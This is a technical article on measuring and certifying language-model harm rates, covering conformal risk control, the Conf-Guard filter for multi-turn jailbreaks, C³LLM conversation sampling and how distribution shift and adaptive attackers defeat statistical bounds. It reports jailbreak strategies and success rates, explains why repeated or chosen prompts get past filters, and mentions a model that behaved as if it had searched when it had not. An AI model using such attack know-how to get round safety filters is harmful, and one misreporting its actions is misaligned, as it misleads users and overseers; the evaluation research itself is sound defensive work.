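Real filters refuse more prompts than an ideal filter would, because risk scores do not perfectly separate harmful from harmless responses. If 5% of responses are harmful, and a filter catches four-fifths of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones, it refuses 4% + 9.5% = 13.5% of prompts.

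Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a different target, the harm rate among answered prompts. Let a be the share of prompts that the system answers. Harmful responses to those prompts can make up at most αa of all prompts. The other 1 − a get refusals, and at worst every one of them would have had a harmful response. Therefore

μ ≤ αa + (1 − a), so 1 − a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

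For a 5% harm rate and a 1% target, the minimum is 4.04%. Kotte's general formula replaces the 1 in the denominator with M, the largest possible loss. With yes-or-no labels, a score that ranks every harmful response above every harmless one achieves the minimum.

The two minimums are almost equal, but the targets can be very different for a poor filter. A filter that refuses 80% of prompts at random reduces harmful responses from 5% to 1% of all prompts, which meets the first target. But 5% of the answers that users receive are still harmful, and refusing more prompts at random would not change that. Even the better filter above, which meets the 1% target exactly, has a harm rate of about 1.16% among answered prompts, because it answers only 86.5% of all prompts.

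*CORA* (2026) blurs this difference. It applies conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a phone. The loss is 1 when a proposed action is harmful and the filter lets the agent carry it out. With a 1% target, the paper states that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful. But the proof bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. If the filter blocks half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful.

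Kotte measured errors in tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, where the minimum share of answers a system must withhold can be very high. One dataset of factual questions had an average error rate of 80%, so a system would have to leave at least 78% of the questions unanswered to get the error rate among its answers down to 10%. For finding names in news text, meeting the same target would require withholding at least 15.6% of answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24%, and at least 35.6% from a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%.

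Kotte suggests measuring μ before calibrating, because a developer who cannot accept the minimum number of refusals needs a better model or a looser target. Above that minimum, the choice of bound affects how many combinations of model, dataset, score and target can be certified. Across 716 combinations, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 at strict targets, a bound that also uses the variance certified 72, and a test that treats the data as a series of bets certified 80. Kotte also found that thresholds often fail when reused on a different dataset.

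### When a stricter filter can look worse

Conformal risk control requires a monotone loss, one that never rises as the filter gets stricter. The share of all prompts for which a harmful response passes the filter is monotone, because extra strictness can only turn answers into refusals. The harm rate among answered prompts is not monotone, because a stricter filter can block harmless responses and leave the harmful ones. If a system answers 100 prompts and two responses are harmful, the rate is 2%, but blocking 50 of the harmless responses raises it to 4%. Monotonicity can also fail when a filter replaces a flagged response with a second attempt, since the second response may be harmful when the first was not.

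Without monotonicity, the second step of the proof fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) examines their counterexample, in which every threshold except the strictest has the same unsafe loss rate and the results at different thresholds are independent. The rule picks the most lenient threshold that looks safe on the calibration set, and with enough thresholds, at least one of the unsafe ones nearly always looks safe by chance.

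With 999 prompts, a 1% target and a true rate of 2% at each unsafe threshold, a single unsafe threshold satisfies the rule only about 0.5% of the time. The expected loss is 0.75% with 100 unsafe thresholds, which is within the target, but almost 2% with 1,000. Releasing whichever of many models passes a test creates the same problem.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). The developer can subtract this amount from the target before applying the rule. For 100 thresholds, the amount is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.56 points with 100,000. A developer with a 1% target would need about 32,000 prompts for the reduced target to be above zero. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when losses are rare, but for some distributions the rule's expected loss does exceed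 the target by an amount of this order.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead asks how much the result depends on any single calibration example. If adding or removing one changes the expected loss by at most β, the developer can calibrate to α − β and still meet the target α. This can handle the harm rate among answered prompts if the loss is

1{harmful and answered} − α · 1{answered} + α

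where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when at most a share α of the answered prompts get a harmful response.

Angelopoulos tested the approach on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images. The classifier could decline to label an image, and the target was 90% accuracy on the images it did label. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, which doesn't require monotonicity, also met the target but labelled fewer images. Even with the correction, the guarantee is weaker than a proof because Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data. A correction of 0.6 percentage points is small next to a 10% error target but would take up more than half of a 1% harm target.

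Many systems have several filters. *MultiRisk* (2025) applies them in a fixed order, and the first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines what the system does, such as declining to answer. Adjusting one threshold changes which prompts reach the later filters, so the method sets the thresholds together, with a separate limit for each risk.

### Choosing a system prompt

Developers can also use bounds of this type to choose settings other than a filter. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses them to choose a system prompt. It computes an upper limit on some measure of risk for each candidate prompt and discards those whose limit is too high. The developer can then pick the most helpful remaining prompt using the same data.

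The chatbot experiment compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries from a public Anthropic dataset. Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, generated the responses, and the Detoxify classifier scored their toxicity. A system prompt was acceptable only if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses would score 0.05 or less. On new queries, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score missed the 92.5% target, while the one that the method selected met it. When asked about sabotaging a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt and refused to answer under the second.

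The requirement was loose for a harm target. If "harmful" means a toxicity score above 0.05, the requirement allows a harm rate of 7.5% and doesn't limit how toxic the harmful responses can be.

Zollo and colleagues also computed a bound on the median toxicity score for prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. The bound computed from ordinary queries was 0.00078, but the actual median on the hostile prompts was 0.00083, so the bound narrowly failed. Reweighting the ordinary queries to resemble the hostile ones gave a valid bound of 0.0154, almost 19 times the actual median.

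### Limiting the worst responses

A harm rate counts all harmful responses equally. Graded scores can separate serious harm from mild harm, but their average can still be low when a few responses are seriously harmful. If 5% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, but the average over the worst 10% is 0.5.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for controlling this second kind of average, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. It provides more information than the harm rate only when the scores are graded. With yes-or-no labels and a harm rate below 10%, the average over the worst tenth is ten times the harm rate.

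Their method samples several responses to each calibration prompt and keeps those that a machine scores below a cutoff. The loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the responses it keeps. Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so the loss never falls, which satisfies the monotonicity condition. The developer picks the highest cutoff such that the upper confidence limit stays within the target at that cutoff and every lower one. The result holds however much the machine's scores differ from the human ratings.

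In the experiment, Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from a public toxicity benchmark. Chen and colleagues used scores from the original Detoxify classifier in place of human ratings, and scores from versions they had retrained on biased data as the machine ratings. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.57 to 0.78. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter or tenth. The method met its targets on the test prompts.

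A deployed system would keep sampling until a response scored below the cutoff, so a stricter target means more computation per answer. Less computation was needed when the machine's scores agreed better with the simulated human ratings. The version that needed the fewest samples has a guarantee proven only in the limit of infinitely many calibration prompts. Two other versions, which are more cautious, have guarantees for any number of calibration prompts, but they needed more samples per answer, especially when the target concerned only the worst tenth.

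### Conf-Guard: stopping an attack in mid-conversation

Jailbreaks often take several turns, each of which looks innocent. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) designed *Conf-Guard* to end such a conversation before the user sees a harmful response. After the model generates each response, Conf-Guard scores the safety of the conversation so far, giving low scores to suspicious content. If the score is at or below a threshold, it withholds the response and ends the conversation.

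The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each labelled with the last turn at which the system could stop in time. The loss is 1 if the system stops later than that. The developer chooses a success rate γ, and the method picks the most lenient threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of the n calibration conversations in time. With 416 conversations and γ = 90%, the threshold must stop at least 376 in time. A new malicious conversation from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of showing the user a harmful response.

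This guarantee bounds the success rate of attacks, which differs from the harm rate across all traffic. If 1% of conversations are attacks and at most 10% of those succeed, attacks produce harmful responses in at most 0.1% of conversations. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee is much stronger than one for a random conversation, since most conversations contain no attack. But the calibration set has no benign conversations, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many benign conversations the system ends by mistake.

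The guarantee requires conversations to be exchangeable, but not the turns within them, so attackers may adapt to the model's replies during a conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could hire red teams at random from a fixed pool. The guarantee would then hold for further conversations with attackers drawn at random from the same pool.

The score combines an existing jailbreak classifier with a measure of how unusual a response is, calculated as its average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of benign conversations. This measure uses benign conversations, which developers have plenty of, rather than attacks, which are hard to collect.

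The evaluation used six datasets. In four of them, an AI attacker used 13 known jailbreak strategies on ten topics against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The other two used human red teamers' attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and benign conversations from real users. Each model appeared once with its normal behaviour and once with instructions to put compliance above safety. The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from small dips that sampling noise can explain.

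To compare filters, they set each one to end 5% of benign conversations by mistake and measured how many attacks still succeeded:

| Attacks and target model | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacker, GPT-5 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| AI attacker, GPT-5 told to comply | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| AI attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| AI attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro told to comply | 13.0% | 12.5% |
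| Human attackers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human attackers, Gemini 2.5 Flash told to comply | 56.2% | 47.2% |

Attacks by people were much harder to stop. In the last row, ending 5% of benign conversations still left almost half of the attacks successful, and ending 15% left about 19% successful. A developer could demand 95% protection against such attacks and get a valid threshold, but it would end more benign conversations than most users would tolerate. The figures for human attackers have margins of error of up to about ten percentage points because each test included fewer than 90 attacks.

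Zhang and colleagues found that the guarantee still held with as few as 15 calibration conversations, and that 60 gave nearly the same results as 416. The first finding follows from conformal theory, but only as an average over calibration sets. With 15 conversations and γ = 90%, the threshold must be set so that the filter stops all 15 in time. If more than 10% of attacks would succeed without the filter, about one in five calibration sets of that size still gives a filter that lets more than 10% of attacks through.

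Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of unfamiliar attacks by calibrating on ten of the 13 strategies and testing on the other three, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. Attack success mostly stayed within the target but exceeded it in some cases, such as when the score came from the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. The theorem does not cover this test, because the test conversations are not exchangeable with the calibration conversations. The test was also fairly mild, since the same AI attacker carried out all 13 strategies on the same ten topics. They list the constant development of new jailbreak techniques as one of the two main limitations of their work.

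## Why each bound belongs to one prompt distribution

Conf-Guard's guarantee covers only conversations from the same source as its calibration set. Bounds computed by counting harmful responses likewise cover only the source of the prompts tested. The same model can have a very different harm rate on prompts from another source.

### The harm rate as a weighted average

The harm rate is the average of the per-prompt harm probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs:

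p = Σ D(x) q(x)

D(x) is the probability that D produces the prompt x. The model and the judge determine q(x), and the source of the prompts determines the weight D(x).

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.001% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hostile ones. If 1% of the prompts are hostile, the harm rate is

0.99 × 0.001% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.2%

If 10% are hostile, the same calculation gives 2%. Hostile prompts cause more than 99% of the harm in both cases, so the harm rate is nearly proportional to their share. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% could mean that the developer has made the model safer, or just that half as many people are attacking it.

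A tester who draws 3,000 prompts from a source with no hostile ones has a 97% chance of finding no harmful responses and reporting an upper limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. That limit is correct for the source, but the true harm rate is 0.2% for users who send 1% hostile prompts.

Williams and colleagues published harm rates for GPT-5.4 under two real distributions, ordinary ChatGPT traffic and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts:

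| Type of harm | Ordinary traffic | Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.014% | 16.9% | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 0.0037% | 1.3% | 350 |
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% | 330 |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 0.11% | 6.7% | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% | – |

No single multiplier converts the rates in one column into those in the other. Violence is 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the Challenging Prompts but only an eighth as common in ordinary traffic. The Challenging Prompts produced no failures involving non-violent wrongdoing, but ordinary traffic produced about one per 9,000 turns.

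Which of two models is safer can even depend on D. GPT-5.1 assisted with violent wrongdoing little more than half as often as GPT-5 in traffic, but more than twice as often on the Challenging Prompts. In 13 cases, the rate in traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The rate on the Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance.

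### What an average can hide

Suppose a group of prompts makes up a share w of D and has its own harm rate, p_g. The group contributes w × p_g to the overall harm rate, and the other prompts contribute at least zero, so

p_g ≤ p / w

An overall limit of 0.1% on the harmful-response rate allows a rate as high as 10% in a group that makes up 1% of the prompts. The group could be all prompts written in Welsh, or all questions about medication doses. If it makes up 0.1% of the prompts or less, the model could respond harmfully to every prompt in it and still be within the limit.

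Looking at the group's own results barely tightens the limit on its harm rate. A sample of 3,000 prompts contains about 30 from a group with a 1% share, and 30 responses with no harmful ones give a limit of 9.5%. To show that the group's harm rate is at most 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts from that group. Collecting them by drawing from D would take about 300,000 draws, so sampling the group directly requires far fewer prompts if the tester can identify its members in advance.

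Readers can also apply separate limits for each group to a different mix of prompts. If U_g is the limit for group g and v_g is the group's share in the new mix, the new harm rate is at most Σ v_g U_g. For example, with limits of 0.002% for ordinary prompts and 25% for hostile ones, a mix with 5% hostile prompts has a harm rate of at most about 1.25%. The limits must all hold at once, so the tester has to divide δ among the groups.

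This works only if the distribution of prompts within each group stays the same. Hostile prompts written with a new technique may be far more effective than those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a prompt can greatly change its harm probability.

### C³LLM: the same model under four distributions

Wang and colleagues' method, C³LLM, bounds the probability of a catastrophic response in a conversation. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

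Wang and colleagues started from 68 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Of these, 28 were about chemical and biological weapons and 40 were about cybercrime. For each request, they used three language models to come up with people or books connected with the topic and write five questions about each. For a request about explosives, for example, the questions might be about Alfred Nobel's work. After removing duplicates, they kept 100 questions per request. They then linked pairs of questions that were similar in meaning but not near-copies, to form a network for each request.

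A conversation consists of five different questions from one network. Wang and colleagues chose them in four ways:

- **Random with jailbreaks.** Each question is a random pick from the 100, and each has a 20% chance of following a jailbreak text. About two-thirds of conversations therefore contain at least one jailbreak.
- **Path.** The last question is a random pick, and the sampler works backwards from it along the links, so that neighbouring questions are related.
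- **Path to a harmful end.** The sampler works in the same way, but the last question must be similar to the original harmful request.
- **Adaptive.** If the model answers a question, the sampler favours linked questions closer to the harmful request by 2.5 to 1. If the model refuses, it favours those further away by the same ratio.

The adaptive sampler responds to the model, but it follows a fixed random rule and restarts for each conversation, so the conversations are still independent draws from one distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval requires this.

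For every request and distribution, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o as the judge and computed a two-sided 95% interval. These are the median limits over the 40 cybercrime requests:

| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Path to a harmful end | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
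| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

DeepSeek-R1 had its highest harm rate under the jailbreak distribution, while Claude Sonnet 4 had its lowest. Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks did little against the safer models and that asking a sequence of related questions often worked better. A tester who used only the jailbreak distribution would have concluded that a typical cybercrime request had at most about a 21% chance of getting a catastrophic response from Claude. Under the adaptive distribution, the lower bound on that chance is almost 20% for the same 40 requests.

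Comparisons between models also depend on the prompt distribution. On the chemical and biological requests, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large had identical median intervals of 55–82% when the conversations contained jailbreaks. With adaptive conversations, DeepSeek's interval fell to 21–49%, but Mistral's fell only to 45–74%. Intervals also vary by topic. For gpt-oss-120b, the adaptive interval was 32–61% for cybercrime but only 1–14% for 30 requests about other illegal activities.

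Testers can also change the harm rate by adjusting the sampler's settings. In experiments with a single request, more frequent jailbreaks generally raised the bounds for DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, and longer conversations raised them for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. Changing the number of questions from 50 to 150 had only a modest effect, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on particular questions. However, the same three language models produced every version of the question set.

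The great strength of C³LLM is that 50 random conversations are enough to bound the harm rate over all of the roughly nine billion possible orderings of five questions from 100. But with 50 conversations, the upper limit can't fall below 7.1%, even when none of them is harmful. C³LLM is therefore much better for showing that a model is dangerous under some distribution than for showing that it is safe.

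Each interval also applies to one request and one distribution. The "70% lower bound" for the worst model is a median over 40 requests, so half the requests have lower bounds of 70% or less.

Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the results of asking each question by itself. For DeepSeek on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-question result in 157 of 160 combinations of request and distribution. Part of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to respond harmfully instead of one. If each of five questions independently had a 20% chance of producing a harmful response, the conversation would have a 67% chance of producing at least one. When they instead compared their limits with fixed five-question conversations, the number of combinations fell from 157 to 22. They describe both comparisons as rough.

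*Lumos* (2025) describes similar conversation distributions in plain language, including how to pick each question and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. It specifies 1,000 sampled conversations instead of 50, which would lower the upper limit after a test with no harmful responses from 7.1% to about 0.37%.

### The same method applied to bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same approach for bias. Its method, LLMCert-B, takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as "male" and "female", and puts the same random prefix before each one. A detector then checks whether the model treats the groups differently. Repeating this with 50 random prefixes gives a Clopper–Pearson interval that bounds the probability of unbiased responses.

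The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks with occasional random changes, and one jailbreak with noise added to its numerical representation inside the model. On 250 prompt sets about professions, Mistral-7B's average interval for the rate of unbiased responses was 92–100% with random tokens, 22–42% with jailbreak mixtures and 30–52% with the noisy jailbreak. On 48 prompt sets about racial stereotypes, its interval with jailbreak mixtures was 85–99%. Changing either the prefixes or the prompts that followed them could therefore greatly change the result.

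GPT-4 gave unbiased responses to the profession prompts 99.9% of the time when the researchers used their main jailbreak unaltered. With random mixtures built around that jailbreak, the interval for the unbiased-response rate was 80–96%. Testing only the well-known, unaltered jailbreak would therefore have missed most of the measured bias. However, the bias detector agreed with human judgments in only 76% of cases on these prompts, so some of that bias may be detector error. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their certificates as covering average behaviour under each distribution rather than the worst case.

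### Where test prompts come from

The prompts in a public benchmark are easy to obtain and reuse, but they are usually chosen by someone rather than sampled at random. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that testers often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

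Suppose a model answers each of AdvBench's 520 prompts 100 times without a harmful response. The 52,000 responses give an upper limit of about 0.006% on the average harm rate for those 520 prompts. For the wider population of prompts, the limit is 0.57%, the same as after one response to each prompt, and it holds only if the 520 prompts are like random draws from that population.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, illustrates the difference with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not in the larger population of questions. The report also recommends a more elaborate statistical model that can narrow the intervals but requires further assumptions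 about the questions.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the ordinary messiness of real use, and models can detect the difference. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production transcripts. None of the six groups was a benchmark of harmful requests. But if a model behaves better on prompts it can identify as tests, a bound estimated from those prompts may not hold for prompts that look real.

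A prompt generator such as C³LLM's solves the sampling problem. The tester knows the distribution, can draw as many independent prompts as the budget allows, and can publish the program so that others can repeat the test. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, give each base request between 100 and 200 possible system prompts, built from a bank of jailbreak roles and instructions. But a generator leaves out everything its author did not think of. The author also chooses its probabilities, so a harm rate of 30% under a generator does not measure how often users will get harmful responses.

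User traffic contains each kind of prompt at a realistic frequency. Before releasing a model, Williams and colleagues take conversations from the previous model's traffic, remove the last response and have the new model write a replacement. They use the share of harmful replacements as their forecast of the harm rate after release. Their forecasts for the GPT-5 series were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured.

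A test of how much the change in traffic mattered had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own traffic about two months later. The two harm rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Larger forecast errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

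Harm rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic. New tools, world events and seasonal habits can change that traffic. Traffic from an old model also can't contain requests that users will make only once a new model can handle them.

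Outside researchers usually cannot get this traffic. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a set of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 of these conversations to predict harm rates in OpenAI's current traffic, and 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

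The prompt distribution varies even within WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided its English prompts by date, type of user and region. They compared the parts with MAUVE, a similarity score that is lower when the difference is larger. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between regions. They also trained small models on prompts from one part and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons against models trained on data that included the tested part. The comparisons measured answer quality, not harm, but they show that these differences between users are large enough to affect how well a model performs.

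### How far a bound can stretch

A tester can extend a bound for D to another distribution, Q, if D and Q are close enough. The model and the judge must stay the same, so that q(x) does not change and only the prompts' frequencies do. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The simplest case uses the density ratio, r(x) = Q(x)/D(x), which is how many times as common a prompt is under Q as under D. The harm rate under Q is

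p_Q = Σ Q(x) q(x) = Σ D(x) r(x) q(x)

If no prompt is more than ten times as common under Q as under the original distribution, then r(x) is at most 10 and p_Q is at most 10p. An upper bound of 0.1% on p therefore gives an upper bound of 1% on p_Q.

Another measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q give to any set of prompts. With a distance of 5%, Q can move at most 5% of the probability onto other prompts. At worst, the model responds harmlessly to all the prompts that became rarer and harmfully to all those that replaced them, so

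p_Q ≤ p + 5%

and the limit becomes 5.1%. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a general form of this inequality for arbitrary pairs of distributions.

The chi-squared divergence lies between these two measures. It is the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

χ² = Σ D(x) (r(x) − 1)²

Because r(x) − 1 averages to zero under D, the change in the harm rate equals

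p_Q − p = Σ D(x) (r(x) − 1)(q(x) − p)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of χ² times the variance of q(x). The variance is at most p(1 − p), since q(x) lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

p_Q ≤ p + √(χ² p(1 − p))

For p = 0.1% and χ² = 1, the limit is about 3.3%.

The choice of measure has a large effect on what further testing can achieve. The last column below assumes three million clean responses instead of 3,000, which lowers the limit for D from 0.1% to 0.0001%:

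| Known limit on the shift | Limit for Q after 3,000 clean responses | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Total variation distance at most 5% | 5.1% | 5.0001% |

If we know only a limit on the total variation distance between the tested prompt distribution and a new one, testing a thousand times as many prompts barely tightens the bound for the new distribution, because the uncertainty is about prompts that the test may never have sampled.

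In the earlier example, the share of hostile prompts rose from 1% to 10% and the harm rate from 0.2% to 2%. The largest density ratio is 10, so the first inequality gives a limit of 2.0%, which is almost exact. The total variation distance is 9%, which gives a limit of 9.2%, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.82, which gives a limit of 4.3%. The last two limits are too high mainly because they allow for every additional hostile prompt succeeding, when only 20% do.

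If another distribution includes prompts that D never produces, the density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are both infinite. For example, Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments from their sample. If 5% of all conversations have an attachment, only the total variation inequality can extend a bound from the sample to all conversations, and it adds at least five percentage points to the bound.

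Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, show how cautious such bounds can be. They used data on white wines to set prediction intervals for the quality of red wines, meant to contain the true quality 90% of the time. Intervals that ignored the difference between the wines fell short of 90%, as did intervals that corrected for it with an estimated density ratio. Intervals that allowed for every distribution within a certain distance met the target but were extremely wide. Adding the assumption that the true ratio rises wherever the estimated one does gave much narrower intervals with close to 90% coverage. The improvement depends on that assumption, which a tester would have to justify separately for prompts.

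### Why the distance between prompt distributions is so hard to measure

All three inequalities require an upper limit on the distance between D and Q. A tester can rarely establish one for text, even with large samples from both distributions.

Prompt distributions are hard to compare because there are so many possible prompts. Two samples of 3,000 prompts from the same month of traffic will share few prompts apart from greetings and other short messages, so a direct comparison makes them look almost completely different. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), estimating the total variation distance between distributions over n possible outcomes can take on the order of n/log n samples. With GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so the estimate could take roughly 10⁴⁵ samples. Just telling identical distributions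 from different ones can take on the order of n^(2/3) samples, or about 10³¹ here, according to *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010). These are worst-case figures. Real prompts have structure that could make the task easier, but a tester would need to know that structure to rely on it.

A more practical approach is to train a classifier to tell prompts from D and prompts from Q apart. If each source is equally likely, the best possible classifier is right with probability

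1/2 + TV/2

where TV is the total variation distance, a standard fact that *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for Estimating H-Index in Sublinear Time* (2022) also relies on. A classifier that is right 60% of the time therefore shows that the distance is at least 20%. But one that does no better than chance does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed. To establish a distance of at most 5%, the tester would have to prove that no classifier could be right more than 52.5% of the time.

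Similarity scores have the same weakness. Seegmiller and Preum note that nobody knows the true distribution of text, so researchers have to use proxies. MAUVE, for example, converts each prompt into a list of numbers, groups similar lists and compares how common each group is in the two sets of prompts. The sets can look alike after grouping and still differ in the details that make a model respond harmfully.

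Reweighting the test results by an estimated density ratio can still bias the harm rate, because the estimate has errors. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, for bounded losses, this bias is at most the average absolute error of the estimated ratio times the largest possible loss. For a yes-or-no judge, an average error of 0.01 could therefore put the harm rate off by one percentage point, ten times the 0.1% limit.

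Even a very small shift in the prompt distribution can greatly increase the harm rate. Suppose the model responds harmfully to 0.001% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hostile ones. If the share of hostile prompts rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the harm rate increases sevenfold, from 0.003% to 0.021%. The total variation distance is only 0.09%, so given a prompt equally likely to come from before or after the shift, even the best possible classifier would identify its source correctly just 50.045% of the time. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts. In this example, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.1 hostile prompts before the shift and one after it.

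## Why the bound fails when prompts are chosen to cause harm

Users who change their habits still send mostly ordinary prompts. Someone who wants a harmful response can send nothing but prompts that produce one. Suppose a tester has established a valid upper limit of 0.1% on a model's harm rate:

1. The limit restricts how much of D the dangerous prompts can take up. Prompts that always get a harmful response make up at most 0.1% of D.
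2. It does not rule such prompts out. In a month's log of 30 million prompts, up to 30,000 could get a harmful response every time.
3. Someone who finds one of these prompts, x*, can send it over and over. That person's prompt distribution puts all its probability on x*, so the harm rate under it is q(x*), which can be 1.
4. The limit of 0.1% is still correct, because it describes D, and D has not changed.

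The density-ratio inequality leads to the same conclusion. The prompt x* is 1/D(x*) times as common under the attacker's distribution as under D, so the upper bound on the harmful-response rate under the attacker's distribution is 0.1%/D(x*). This is more than 100% for any prompt rarer than one in a thousand under D.

The third step requires at least one prompt with a high q(x). If every prompt had the same 0.1% chance of a harmful response, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing among them.

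### An attacker who draws at random

Finding a harmful response may take no skill at all. Suppose an attacker simply draws prompts from D, perhaps with the same public prompt generator that the tester used. The chance of at least one harmful response in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1%, an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful response is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. The tester also needed about 3,000 harmless responses to establish the 0.1% limit, because a model exactly at that limit produces at least one failure in 95% of tests of that size. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, the attacker needs about 30,000 tries for the same 95% chance.

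Attackers can also divide the search. If a hundred people send 30 prompts each, only one of them has to succeed and tell the others. If the harm is concentrated in a few prompts, the one they find will keep working. If it is spread evenly, they must start again to get another harmful response, but one set of usable instructions may be all they wanted.

### Trying the same request again and again

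Most attackers want something specific, so they keep trying one request. Let θ be the chance that one try succeeds, where a try may include rewording the request at random. N independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. Across many requests, the result depends on how θ varies, even when its average is fixed at 1%:

| How the success chances vary | Requests broken after 1 try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
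|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average chance of a harmful response per try, repeated tries break the most requests when every request has the same chance. If that average is at most 1%, 100 tries at each request will therefore break at most about 63% of requests, provided the attacker generates tries the same way the tester did.

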